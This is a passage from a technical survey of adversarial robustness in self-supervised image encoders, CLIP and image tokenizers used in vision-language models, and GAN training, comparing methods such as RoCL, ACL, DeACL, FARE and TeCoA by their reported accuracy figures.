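When PGD starts at (0.02, 0.01), the gradient is (0.38, 0.06). Both entries are positive, so PGD raises both numbers until they reach the limit at (0.1, 0.1), where the squared distance is 0.13. The gradient there still points outwards, so further steps change nothing. When PGD starts at (0.02, −0.01), the gradient is (0.42, −0.14), so PGD raises the first number and lowers the second. It ends at the true maximum, (0.1, −0.1), where the squared distance is 0.17.

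If the program draws its start uniformly from the permitted square, it ends at 0.13 in 42.5% of runs. A tester who makes one run can therefore easily overstate the encoder's robustness. With five independent starts, the chance that they all miss the maximum is 1.4%. A trained encoder may have more or fewer of these traps, and checking for them by comparing the results of several starts takes little computation.

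The trap comes from the square shape of the limit. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 instead, one round of Miyato and colleagues' method from the bad start gives 0.096 and a second gives 0.100, where the maximum possible is 0.102.

### Mistaking one image for another

Kim, Tack and Hwang (2020), in *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, attack the identity of the image. Their method, Robust Contrastive Learning (RoCL), builds on SimCLR, a popular contrastive method. The contrastive loss for an embedding z is

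L(z; P, N) = −log [ S(P) / ( S(P) + S(N) ) ]

P holds the embeddings that should match z, and N holds the embeddings of other images. S sums exp(sim(z, u)/τ) over every u in a set, where sim is cosine similarity and τ is a constant, here 0.5. The comparison with other images prevents collapse.

Each training step goes as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of 512 images and makes two versions of each, t(x) and t′(x), by random cropping, flipping and colour changes.
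2. It passes every version through the encoder and then through a projector, a small extra network that outputs 128 numbers.
3. It attacks t(x) with seven PGD steps of 0.007 and a budget of 8/255. The attack raises the contrastive loss of t(x) + δ, with t′(x) as the match and the other images in the batch as N.
4. It computes the contrastive loss of t(x) with two matches, t′(x) and the attacked version.
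5. It adds 1/256 of the contrastive loss of the attacked version, with t′(x) as the match.
6. It updates the encoder and the projector to lower the total.

After 1,000 passes through the data, the developer discards the projector and keeps the encoder. The attack in step 3 doesn't depend on a random start as the other two do. It compares the attacked version with a different crop of the image, so the gradient at zero change is generally not zero.

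Kim and colleagues also tried other ways of pushing the attacked version away from t′(x). Squared distance between embeddings gave almost the same robust accuracy as the contrastive loss (40.1% versus 40.3%) and better clean accuracy (88.4% versus 83.7%). Cosine similarity gave a robust accuracy of only 9.3%. On these scores, the more elaborate contrastive loss has no clear advantage as an attack, but a poor choice of distance can greatly reduce robustness.

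### How robust RoCL is

Researchers usually test an encoder by freezing it and using labels to train a linear classifier on its embeddings. Kim and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. They trained all the robust networks against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, so attacks limited by the ℓ2 norm or the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) were unseen during training.

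| Training | Clean | 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 91.3% | 0.6% | 2.1% | 25.8% |
| RoCL | 83.7% | 40.3% | 63.8% | 76.2% |
| RoCL, classifier trained on attacked images | 80.4% | 47.7% | 66.2% | 75.1% |
| PGD training with labels | 81.6% | 44.5% | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| TRADES with labels | 77.0% | 48.0% | 57.9% | 53.8% |

On these figures, RoCL roughly matches supervised training on the attack it trained against and beats it on most unseen ones. The exception is a smaller ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.25, where PGD training with labels reached 72.3% and RoCL 66.4%. Doubling that budget lowered the supervised network's accuracy by 13 points but RoCL's by less than 3, which may mean that the larger attack worked badly against RoCL. Under an attack devised by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, RoCL scored 77.4%, not far below its clean accuracy, but this is more likely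 due to a badly tuned attack than to real robustness.

Kim and colleagues checked their main score by running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20, and it fell only from 40.3% to 39.7%. However, longer runs of one attack can't expose a weakness that this attack is bad at finding. Two later groups used AutoAttack, which combines several attacks that need no tuning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues measured 23.4% for RoCL in *Decoupled Adversarial Contrastive Learning for Self-supervised Adversarial Robustness* (2022). Luo, Wang and Wang measured 26.1%, and 29.7% with a classifier trained on attacked images, in *Rethinking the Effect of Data Augmentation in Adversarial Contrastive Learning* (2023). Their supervised network scored 46.2%.

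The claim that RoCL matches supervised training therefore fails, and its scores on unseen attacks need the same kind of retest before anyone relies on them. Still, RoCL gave some robustness to an encoder that had almost none, without using labels until the final classifier.

### Separate statistics for clean and attacked images

At about the same time, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) developed a similar method, ACL, in *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning*. They compared three ways of forming the pairs: attacking both versions of an image, attacking only one, or adding the contrastive loss on a clean pair to the loss on an attacked pair. The last ("dual stream") worked best. After fine-tuning with labels, it had 82.2% accuracy on clean images and 52.8% under PGD attack. Attacking both versions without also using a clean pair gave 78.7% and 50.1%, which is worse on clean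 images than not pre-training.

Batch normalisation, a common kind of network layer, rescales values using their average and spread. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so ACL keeps a separate set of normalisation parameters for each and shares all the other weights. With a single set, robust accuracy after fine-tuning dropped from 52.8% to 40.1%.

Anyone who uses such an encoder has to load the right set of parameters. When a linear classifier was trained on attacked images with the encoder frozen, robust accuracy was 44.2% with the parameters for attacked images and 0.3% with those for clean images. With the clean-image parameters, the classifier still labeled 82.6% of clean images correctly, so a test on clean images alone would not reveal the mistake.

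ACL holds up better than RoCL under AutoAttack. Zhang and colleagues measured ACL's accuracy at 42.9% under 20-step PGD and 39.1% under AutoAttack. Their supervised network showed a similar drop of about 4 points.

*When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (2021) introduces AdvCL, which extends this approach with an extra version of each image that keeps only high-frequency content, such as edges and fine texture, and with training on pseudo-labels made by clustering. The clusters come from an encoder already trained on ImageNet, so AdvCL benefits from a much larger dataset. When Luo and colleagues replaced that encoder with one trained on CIFAR-10, AdvCL's robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 42.6% to 37.5%, about the same as ACL's.

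### Two stages instead of one

Learning without labels takes many more passes through the data than learning with them, and attacking every image makes each pass slower. If the first multiplies training time by M and the second by N, doing both at once multiplies it by M × N. DeACL, a method from Zhang and colleagues, does them one after the other, which multiplies training time by about M + N.

In the first stage, they train an ordinary encoder f₁ with SimCLR and no attacks. They then freeze it and train a second encoder f₂ to lower

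d( f₂(x), f₁(x) ) + 2 · d( f₂(x′), f₂(x) )

where d is a cosine distance and x′ is the attacked image. The first term makes f₂ copy the embeddings of f₁ on clean images, and the second keeps its embedding steady under attack. This is the structure of TRADES with embeddings in place of labels. The attack takes five PGD steps of 2/255 and pushes f₂(x′) away from f₁(x).

Because f₁ gives different images different targets, f₂ can't reduce the loss by giving every image the same output. The second stage therefore doesn't need to compare images with each other, and adding such a comparison lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 45.3% to 34.2%. Each stage can also have its own settings. Contrastive learning usually works with very weak weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but using the value from RoCL and ACL in the second stage cut robust accuracy to 34.8%.

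Zhang and colleagues tested the four methods on CIFAR-10 with frozen encoders:

| Method | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (GPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.5% | 23.4% | 3.18 |
| ACL | 42.9% | 39.1% | 2.65 |
| AdvCL | 50.5% | 42.6% | 12.60 |
| DeACL | 54.0% | 45.3% | 0.45 |

DeACL's PGD score is also almost 9 points too high. But DeACL keeps its lead under the stronger attack and comes close to the 46.2% measured for supervised adversarial training of the same kind of network.

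By default, f₂ starts as a copy of f₁. Starting it from random weights lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by less than a point, so the robustness doesn't depend on the inherited weights. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) applies the same loss to existing encoders, so the first encoder doesn't have to be new.

### False negatives

A contrastive loss pushes each image away from other images, including those of the same class. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so in a batch of 512, each picture of a ship has about 50 other ships that the loss treats as non-matches. Researchers call these false negatives.

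*Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) identifies false negatives as a cause of the weakness of contrastive encoders. In four attack settings, SimCLR lost between 71% and 95% of its accuracy, while a version that used labels to avoid false negatives lost between 59% and 88%. Without labels, the remedy is to find images in the batch whose embeddings are suspiciously similar and leave them out of the comparison. This also improved robustness when combined with adversarial training, with little extra computation. The version that used labels was still fragile, which suggests that false negatives explain only part of the problem.

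Attacked images create a related difficulty. In step 3 of RoCL, the attack moves a picture's embedding away from its match and towards other pictures. Step 4 then pulls the clean version and the attacked version together, which can drag the clean version towards the wrong neighbours. Yu, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Asymmetric InfoNCE*, call this "identity confusion" and treat the two versions unequally. They write the similarity as

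α · (clean moves towards attacked) + (1 − α) · (attacked moves towards clean)

The weight α sets how much the clean version's embedding moves toward the attacked version's, rather than the reverse. An ordinary contrastive loss has α = 0.5, so both move equally. With a smaller α, the attacked version moves more. At α = 1, where only the clean version moves, the encoder collapsed and gave every image the same embedding. Values below 0.2 also did worse, so some pull on the clean version seems to help.

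They also give more weight to pushing an attacked image away from other images it has come to resemble. Ignoring false negatives here would push similar images apart, so they correct for the share of non-matches likely to belong to the same class. Leaving out this correction lowered AdvCL's robust accuracy by about a point.

With both changes, RoCL's clean accuracy rose from 83.8% to 85.7% and its robust accuracy from 39.0% to 43.0%. AdvCL gained just under two points on each measure. Yu and colleagues tested robustness with 20-step PGD, which overstates RoCL's robustness by about 16 points, so RoCL's 4-point gain is weak evidence.

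### Strong augmentation

Contrastive learning depends on changing images heavily, because the encoder can match two versions of a picture that look almost alike without learning anything about the object. But heavy changes interfere with adversarial training. When Zhang and colleagues used them in the second stage of DeACL, robust accuracy fell from 45.3% to 6.9%.

Luo and colleagues give two reasons for the conflict. First, heavily altered training images differ from ordinary test images six times as much as mildly altered ones do, on their measure, so robustness learned on them transfers less well. Second, heavy cropping reduces the smallest distance between classes to almost zero. Some pictures contain areas of pure black or white, and a small crop of a black area looks the same whether it came from a cat or a truck. With the mild alterations of supervised training, any two CIFAR-10 images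 from different classes differ by more than 16/255 in at least one pixel value, so attacks that change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can never make them identical.

Choosing a middle strength did not solve the problem, since the best one reached only about 41.8% under AutoAttack. DYNACL instead starts at full strength, reduces it every 50 passes, and ends with almost no alteration beyond flipping. As the alterations become milder, it gives more weight to the loss on attacked pairs and less to the loss on clean pairs. DYNACL raised robust accuracy from ACL's 37.6% to 45.0%.

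A short final stage (DYNACL++) uses the encoder to cluster the training images, treats the clusters as classes, and runs TRADES on them for about 25 passes. This raised robust accuracy to 46.5%, slightly above the supervised network's 46.2%. Even with this stage, training took less time than ACL. Robust overfitting did not appear even after 2,000 passes, whereas the supervised network lost about 12 points when training continued.

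The comparison with supervised training uses plain PGD training on a small network, which is far from the best result possible with labels. DYNACL++ also had lower clean accuracy than the supervised network (79.8% against 84.4%). On CIFAR-100, its robust accuracy was 20.1%, against 23.3% for the supervised network. On STL-10, where most of the images have no labels, its robust accuracy was much higher than the supervised network's (47.2% against 29.2%).

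### Adding labels afterwards

A developer with some labels can start from the label-free encoder and run ordinary adversarial training on the whole network. Kim and colleagues write that this makes RoCL more robust than training from scratch, but most of their ResNet-18 results don't support that. RoCL followed by PGD training reached 40.8%, compared with 44.5% for PGD training from scratch. RoCL followed by TRADES reached 43.9%, compared with 48.0% for TRADES alone. Only a version that kept the contrastive loss during fine-tuning did better than both methods trained from scratch, reaching 49.7%.

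Later tests of RoCL under AutoAttack gave conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues got 47.9% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 46.2% for their supervised baseline. Luo and colleagues got 45.0%, compared with 49.0% for a more carefully tuned baseline. The second comparison deserves more trust because a weak baseline can make any pre-training look useful. In that comparison, ACL beat the baseline by half a point and DYNACL beat it by 1.6 points.

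The advantage may be larger for contrastive encoders trained without labels. In *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023) found that adversarial fine-tuning of the whole network greatly improved these encoders but did little for those whose contrastive loss used labels.

Pre-training mostly saves time when labels are plentiful. An ACL encoder reached 47.4% robust accuracy under PGD after one pass of fine-tuning, and a network with random weights needed 74 more passes to match it. Pre-training improves robustness much more when labels are scarce. Jiang and colleagues kept only 1% of the CIFAR-10 labels, or 500 images. The method of Uesato and colleagues then fell to 30.5% robust accuracy, but reached 50.7% when it started from an ACL encoder. Much of the gap comes from the pseudo-labels, since 87% of them were correct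 with the ACL encoder and only 38% without it. When Luo and colleagues repeated the 1% experiment under AutoAttack, ACL scored 45.7% and DYNACL++ 47.0%.

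## Making an already trained encoder robust

Most developers who need an image encoder download one instead of training it. A common choice is CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images to produce similar embeddings for a picture and a text that describes it. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about pictures, each connect CLIP to a different language model.

An attack on one of these systems often works on the other. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, altered photographs so that OpenFlamingo described them badly, then gave the same photographs to LLaVA. LLaVA's caption score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. (The score, CIDEr, measures agreement with captions that people wrote, and it can exceed 100.)

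Hardening every such system separately takes a lot of compute, so *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder once and then swaps it into LLaVA. The swap works only if the new encoder gives ordinary images nearly the same embeddings as the original, because the rest of LLaVA was trained on the original encoder's embeddings.

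### FARE

The method of Schlarmann and colleagues, FARE, trains a copy φ of the encoder and keeps the original φ₀ frozen. The loss for an image x is

max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖²

PGD again starts from a random point and searches for the altered image z whose embedding is farthest from the original embedding of the clean image. The update then moves z's embedding back toward the original one. The loss uses no labels or text.

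DeACL has one loss term for copying clean embeddings and another for keeping them steady under attack. FARE needs only one term because z can be the clean image, so if the worst distance is small, the distance for the clean image is small too. As in DeACL, the frozen original encoder also prevents collapse.

Schlarmann and colleagues made two passes through ImageNet without its labels, using ten PGD steps of 1/255 per image. Two passes cover about 2.6 million images, or 0.02% of the 12.8 billion processed in CLIP's original training. The attack steps require about ten times as much compute per image, so the total is about 0.2% of the original training compute.

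In trials on a smaller CLIP encoder, raising the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0001 increased accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 29.6% to 34.2%, but reduced accuracy on clean images from other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%. Schlarmann and colleagues chose the lower rate to keep the encoder's general ability.

### Why text matching survives

CLIP can classify a picture without further training. A program compares the picture's embedding with those of texts such as "A photo of a cat" and picks the text with the highest cosine similarity. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that fine-tuning changes these similarities little if it moves the image embedding little. For any text with embedding ψ,

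|cos(φ(x), ψ) − cos(φ₀(x), ψ)| ≤ 2 · ‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖ / max(‖φ(x)‖, ‖φ₀(x)‖)

The proof begins by scaling every embedding to length 1. The change in cosine is then the inner product of the text vector with the difference between the two image vectors, so it can't exceed the length of that difference. The image vectors differ because the embedding has moved and because its length, which the scaling divides by, may have changed. Each of these contributes at most the distance moved divided by the length, which gives the factor of 2.

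For example, if an embedding has length 10 and moves by 0.2, no cosine changes by more than 0.04. If "cat" was ahead of "dog" by more than 0.08, it stays ahead. The same bound holds if the attacked image's embedding φ(z) replaces φ(x), so a small FARE loss also protects the answer under attack. However, the bound doesn't guarantee a small loss on images outside the training set.

### What supervised hardening loses

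An earlier method by Mao and colleagues, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), hardens CLIP with labels. It takes the texts for the ImageNet classes and minimises the usual classification loss on attacked images:

−log[ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ_y)) / Σₖ exp(cos(φ(z), ψₖ)) ]

where ψ_y is the embedding of the text for the correct class and the sum runs over all the classes.

Schlarmann and colleagues find two faults in this loss. It involves only the ImageNet texts, so training can distort how image embeddings relate to other texts. It also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of an embedding, whereas LLaVA uses embeddings without normalizing their length. Retraining the part that connects CLIP to the language model could fix the second fault, but the first has no easy fix.

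They tested LLaVA with each encoder on two captioning and two question-answering datasets:

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

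These averages mix CIDEr scores with percentages, so they are mainly useful for comparing rows. FARE does better than TeCoA at each training budget, and FARE trained at 4/255 beats TeCoA trained at 2/255 in every column.

The results are less one-sided for plain classification. Training with TeCoA at 2/255 raised clean accuracy on ImageNet from 74.9% to 80.2%, but average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets fell from 73.1% to 60.0%. With FARE, that average fell only to 67.0%. Under attack at 2/255, TeCoA averaged 43.6% on the 13 datasets and FARE 43.1%, so FARE's advantage on them is almost entirely in clean accuracy.

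FARE can also reduce an encoder's general ability. On satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 25.4%, slightly below TeCoA's 26.1%. This is probably because FARE preserves the original embeddings only for the kind of image it trains on, and ImageNet contains mostly ordinary photographs.

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also attributes the loss of ability to hardening on a classification dataset, because this differs so much from CLIP's original training. In *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026) try to combine the strengths of TeCoA, which is usually more robust on the classes it trained on, and FARE, which transfers better to new ones. They train one copy of the encoder with each loss and keep a running average of the two sets of weights. Copies trained with different losses drift apart, which makes their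 average unreliable, so each loss also includes a term that pulls the copy's outputs on clean images toward the other's. They report that the combined encoder outperforms both copies trained alone. Unlike FARE alone, the method needs labels.

### Attacks that choose the output

An attacker may want a particular false answer, such as a caption telling the reader to sell their stocks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force six such outputs from LLaVA on 25 images each. With the original CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded, even at a perturbation budget of 2/255. With encoders trained at 2/255, no attempts succeeded at a budget of 2/255, but at 4/255 five succeeded against TeCoA and three against FARE. None succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255.

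These attacks ran for 10,000 steps. With only 500 steps, they were much less successful.

### Discrete image tokenizers

Some newer multimodal models replace CLIP with a discrete image tokenizer, which turns an image into a sequence of entries from a fixed list called a codebook. Its encoder computes a vector hᵢ for each position i in the sequence, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest one in the codebook. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, adapt FARE to these systems:

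min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of Σᵢ ‖hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀)‖² ]

Here θ₀ is the original encoder's weights and θ the new ones. Training changes only the encoder, not the codebook or anything after it. An exact match isn't necessary, because two vectors that are close enough usually have the same nearest codebook entry.

The attack targets the vectors before each is replaced by its nearest entry, since choosing the nearest entry has no useful gradient. Counting changed entries would also be a poor test of success, because on unprotected tokenizers even attacks that failed to change the final answer altered about 125 of the 128 entries.

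Bhagwatkar and colleagues compared this label-free attack with a supervised one that used labels and gradients from the entire classifier. They ran both for 100 steps on 500 images, against classifiers built on three tokenizers. The label-free attack usually did almost as much damage, but it was weaker at small perturbation budgets. It is therefore good enough to train on, but a tester who relied on it alone could overestimate robustness to small changes. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used supervised attacks to test their hardened tokenizers.

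### Choosing a training budget

UniTok is a tokenizer that can also classify images by matching them to text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues hardened it at four budgets, with one pass through ImageNet each time, and tested it with AutoAttack. These are its average accuracies on three datasets:

| Training budget | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
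| 4/255 | 82.4% | 60.3% | 36.0% |
| 8/255 | 77.8% | 65.1% | 50.1% |
| 12/255 | 72.8% | 61.8% | 51.5% |
| 16/255 | 66.7% | 58.7% | 49.3% |

A developer can rule out 16/255 immediately, because 12/255 is better in every column. The choice among the others depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose that a share p of the images carry an attack at 4/255 and that every mistake costs the same. Moving from a training budget of 4/255 to 8/255 loses 4.6 points on clean images and gains 14.1 on attacked ones, so it pays when

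14.1 · p > 4.6 · (1 − p),

or when p is above about 25%. Moving on to 12/255 loses 5.0 points and gains only 1.4, so p would have to exceed 78%. Hardening at 4/255 costs just 1.7 clean points and pays once p passes about 5%.

If attacks stay within 2/255, the threshold for choosing 8/255 over 4/255 rises to about 49%, and 12/255 is never worth choosing. A successful attack may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, which favours the larger budgets. Training at twice the expected attack budget is a reasonable starting point here, but these figures are averages, and results differ widely between datasets. At a training budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack at 4/255 was 82.7% on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, and 23.6% on ImageNet itself. Developers are better off making this calculation with results from their own task.

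The hardened tokenizer also made a larger system more robust. Bhagwatkar and colleagues put the version trained at 8/255 into a model that combines UniTok with a 7-billion-parameter language model, and changed nothing else. Average accuracy on three question-answering datasets under attack at 4/255 rose from 6.4% to 39.4%, but clean accuracy fell from 66.9% to 59.1%.

They also compared label-free hardening with supervised training of a whole classifier on Imagenette, using another tokenizer, TiTok. Under attack at 2/255, accuracy was 79.4% with supervised training and 64.4% with label-free hardening. They then moved each tokenizer into FuseLIP, a model that embeds images and text together. On one image-retrieval task, clean accuracy was 71.8% with the original tokenizer, 60.4% with the label-free version and 15.2% with the supervised one.

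This is an extreme case of lost ability, since Imagenette has only ten classes. The supervised training also changed the codebook, which FuseLIP's developers had assumed would stay fixed, so incompatibility may explain some of the drop. Label-free training was also faster, taking 1.17 seconds per image and training step compared with 2.56 for supervised training, because it computes gradients only for the tokenizer's encoder.

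### Training the whole multimodal model

A developer can train the connected system on attacked images instead of swapping in an encoder. This requires correct captions or answers, so it isn't label-free.

Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, adversarially trained LLaVA using three PGD steps and a budget of 4/255. They updated the language model and the layer that connects it to the encoder, but kept the encoder fixed. With ordinary CLIP as the encoder, training lowered the average clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and question-answering accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5%. Both scores were zero under their strongest attack. The attack could still corrupt the embeddings before they reached the parts being trained, which probably left those parts with little to learn from.

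They then started from an encoder already adversarially trained on a very large set of captioned web images. Training the rest of the system improved both captioning and question answering under the strongest attack at 8/255, raising the captioning score from 41.6 to 43.5 and question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. On clean images, the same training lowered captioning by 4.0 points and question answering by 2.5. Updating the encoder as well lowered the captioning score under attack to 35.1, so a developer starting with a robust encoder should leave it frozen at this stage.

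Most of the robustness came from the encoder. In the same test, LLaVA with a FARE encoder scored 13.0 in captioning and 14.2% in question answering. Malik and colleagues attribute the lower scores to FARE's requirement that embeddings stay close to CLIP's, but their comparison doesn't isolate that cause, because the web-trained encoder had also seen far more attacked images than FARE's two passes through ImageNet provide. Dropping the requirement also isn't enough by itself. An encoder trained adversarially on ImageNet labels, with no tie to CLIP, scored only 7.3 in captioning and 10.1% in question answering.

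These comparisons depend heavily on the strength of the attack. The FARE system scored 39.0 in captioning under a single run of PGD at 8/255, but only 13.0 under the stronger test, which tries several correct captions as targets and repeats the attack on images where it has not yet succeeded.

### Keeping clean accuracy with several encoders

Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, aim to avoid any loss on clean images. They defend against attackers who build altered images from a public encoder without knowing what the final system does. Their method, ZePAD, adversarially fine-tunes two public encoders and trains a third on the developer's own clean images. Each encoder gets its own classifier, and the system averages the three sets of class probabilities with weights proportional to

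cᵢ = mᵢ · exp(3(mᵢ − 0.5)),

where mᵢ is the highest probability that classifier i gives to any class. A classifier with a top probability of 0.9 gets about six times the weight of one at 0.5. The idea is that the third encoder will be more confident on clean images and the hardened pair on attacked ones.

With encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and an attack budget of 10/255, average accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 22.4% to 78.3%, and clean accuracy from 93.3% to 93.6%. But the "zero-sacrifice" label isn't accurate in every case. One of the 11 encoders lost 3.8 points of clean accuracy, and the average loss was 1.9 points when the attacker had both public encoders.

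The third encoder preserves clean accuracy. In a test on animal photographs, removing it lowered clean accuracy from 91.7% to 84.5%, slightly below the undefended system's 85.0%. The method avoids the loss of clean accuracy that hardening usually causes, but it has to run three encoders for every image and needs labels for both the fine-tuning and the classifiers.

Part of the robustness comes from the attacker not knowing the whole system. In the same test, combining three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack from 35.5% to 59.4%, because an attack built for one encoder often fails on another. Even in the harder setting, which Lei and colleagues call "white-box", the attacker has access to the two public encoders but not the third. These results therefore don't show how well ZePAD would withstand an attack that uses gradients from the complete system.

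### Attacks through text

Making an image encoder robust does not protect the text encoder paired with it. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) applies FARE's loss to CLIP's text encoder, with a limit on the number of characters an attacker may change. The attack, part of a method called LEAF, makes one change in two stages. It first puts a space at each of 50 random positions in turn and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters at that position.

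This raised accuracy on news items with one altered character from 44.5% to 63.3%. Random changes, made without a search, gave more than half of the improvement, whereas the random noise that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy tested on images did not. The method also had to exclude changes that create a new English word. Without that rule, the hardened text encoder matched images less well, and clean ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.7% to 65.5%.

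Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the image and text encoders separately, and found that a system needs both trained encoders to withstand attacks on images as well as attacks on text. They did not study attacks that change an image and its text together.

Users can also attack LLaVA through its language model by typing a harmful request. Schlarmann and colleagues paired 40 such requests with images altered to make LLaVA comply. At a perturbation budget of 16/255, it complied with 24 requests with the original CLIP and 15 with FARE. With unaltered images, it complied with 12 and 13 respectively, so most of the harmful answers that remained with FARE did not require an attack on the image.

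## Training a generator against a discriminator

The encoders in the last two sections turn images into numbers. The generator of a generative adversarial network (GAN) turns numbers into images, and the discriminator detects the generator's failures without labels. GANs are meant to produce realistic images, but several defences against attack also build on them.

### The game and its updates

Goodfellow and colleagues write the game as

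min over G of max over D of V(D, G),

V(D, G) = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(G(z))) ]

Here x is a real image, z is a list of random numbers, and G(z) is the image the generator makes from z. The discriminator D estimates the probability that an image is real. V is high when the discriminator gives real images probabilities near 1 and generated images probabilities near 0, so training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. Adversarial training for robustness has the same min-max form, but the inner search here runs over the discriminator's parameters instead of over small changes to an image, so there is no perturbation budget.

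Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of real images and generates an equally large batch of samples.
2. It adjusts the discriminator's parameters to raise V on these two batches, with the generator fixed.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 until it has made k discriminator updates. Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, the cheapest choice.
4. It generates a new batch and adjusts the generator's parameters to lower V, with the discriminator fixed.

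The gradient in step 4 passes back through the discriminator to the pixels of each sample, then through the generator to its parameters. The generator never receives a real image, so everything it learns about the data comes through this gradient.

### What the best discriminator measures

Suppose the generator is fixed and the discriminator can be any function at all. If an image x has probability p in the data and q among the generated samples, it contributes

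p · log D + q · log(1 − D)

to V. The derivative with respect to D is p/D − q/(1 − D), which is zero at

D = p / (p + q).

To find the value of V at this point, let m = (p + q)/2, so that D = p/(2m) and 1 − D = q/(2m). Each factor of 2 contributes −log 2, and what remains is two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences:

V = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p, q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) between two distributions p and q is the average of the KL divergence from p to their mixture m and the one from q to m. The KL divergence from p to q generally differs from the one from q to p, but comparing both distributions with m removes this asymmetry, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains. JSD is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it reaches its maximum, log 2, when they don't overlap.

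For example, suppose that half the real images show cats and half show dogs, while the generator makes cats 90% of the time. The best discriminator gives a cat a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 0.357, of being real, and a dog 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.833. Then

V = 0.5 log 0.357 + 0.5 log 0.833 + 0.9 log 0.643 + 0.1 log 0.167 ≈ −1.183.

If the generator matched the data, the best discriminator would output 0.5 for every input and V would be −log 4, or about −1.386. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is half the difference between this value and the actual generator's V under its best discriminator, or about 0.102.

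The generator lowers V by making more dogs, because each generated dog contributes log 0.167 = −1.79, while each generated cat contributes only log 0.643 = −0.44. If 80% of its output is cats and the discriminator adapts, V falls to about −1.285 and the JSD falls to about 0.051.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that repeating such steps brings the generator's distribution to that of the data. The proof assumes that the discriminator reaches its best response before every generator update and that the updates change the generator's probabilities directly. In practice, the discriminator gets only a few updates at a time, and the generator's updates change the parameters of a network, which affect the probabilities of many images at once. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* therefore describes the minimax version as mainly of interest for theoretical analysis.

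### How failures teach the generator

A generator fails when the discriminator classifies its sample as fake. The gradient of the discriminator's output with respect to that sample gives the direction to change each pixel to make the discriminator score the sample as more real.

How much the generator learns from a failure depends on the loss. A discriminator typically computes a score s for a sample and converts it into D = σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), the probability that the sample is real. If the generator minimizes log(1 − D), the derivative of its loss with respect to s is −D. A sample with D = 0.5 therefore gives a gradient of size 0.5, and one with D = 0.01 gives a gradient of size 0.01. The generator learns least from the most obvious failures, which is a serious problem early in training, when nearly all samples are obvious failures.

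Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training the generator to maximize log D(G(z)), known as the non-saturating loss, instead of minimizing log(1 − D(G(z))). The derivative of log D(G(z)) with respect to the discriminator's logit is 1 − D, so a sample with D = 0.01 produces a signal of 0.99 rather than 0.01. The most obviously fake samples then have the most influence on the generator's training, while the equilibrium stays the same.

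*Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) shows that the signal can also fade later in training. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers can produce only images on a thin surface of at most 100 dimensions, while the space of all images has thousands of dimensions. Real images also seem to lie close to a thin surface. Two such surfaces almost never coincide over any sizeable part, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly. The JSD is then log 2, however close the surfaces are.

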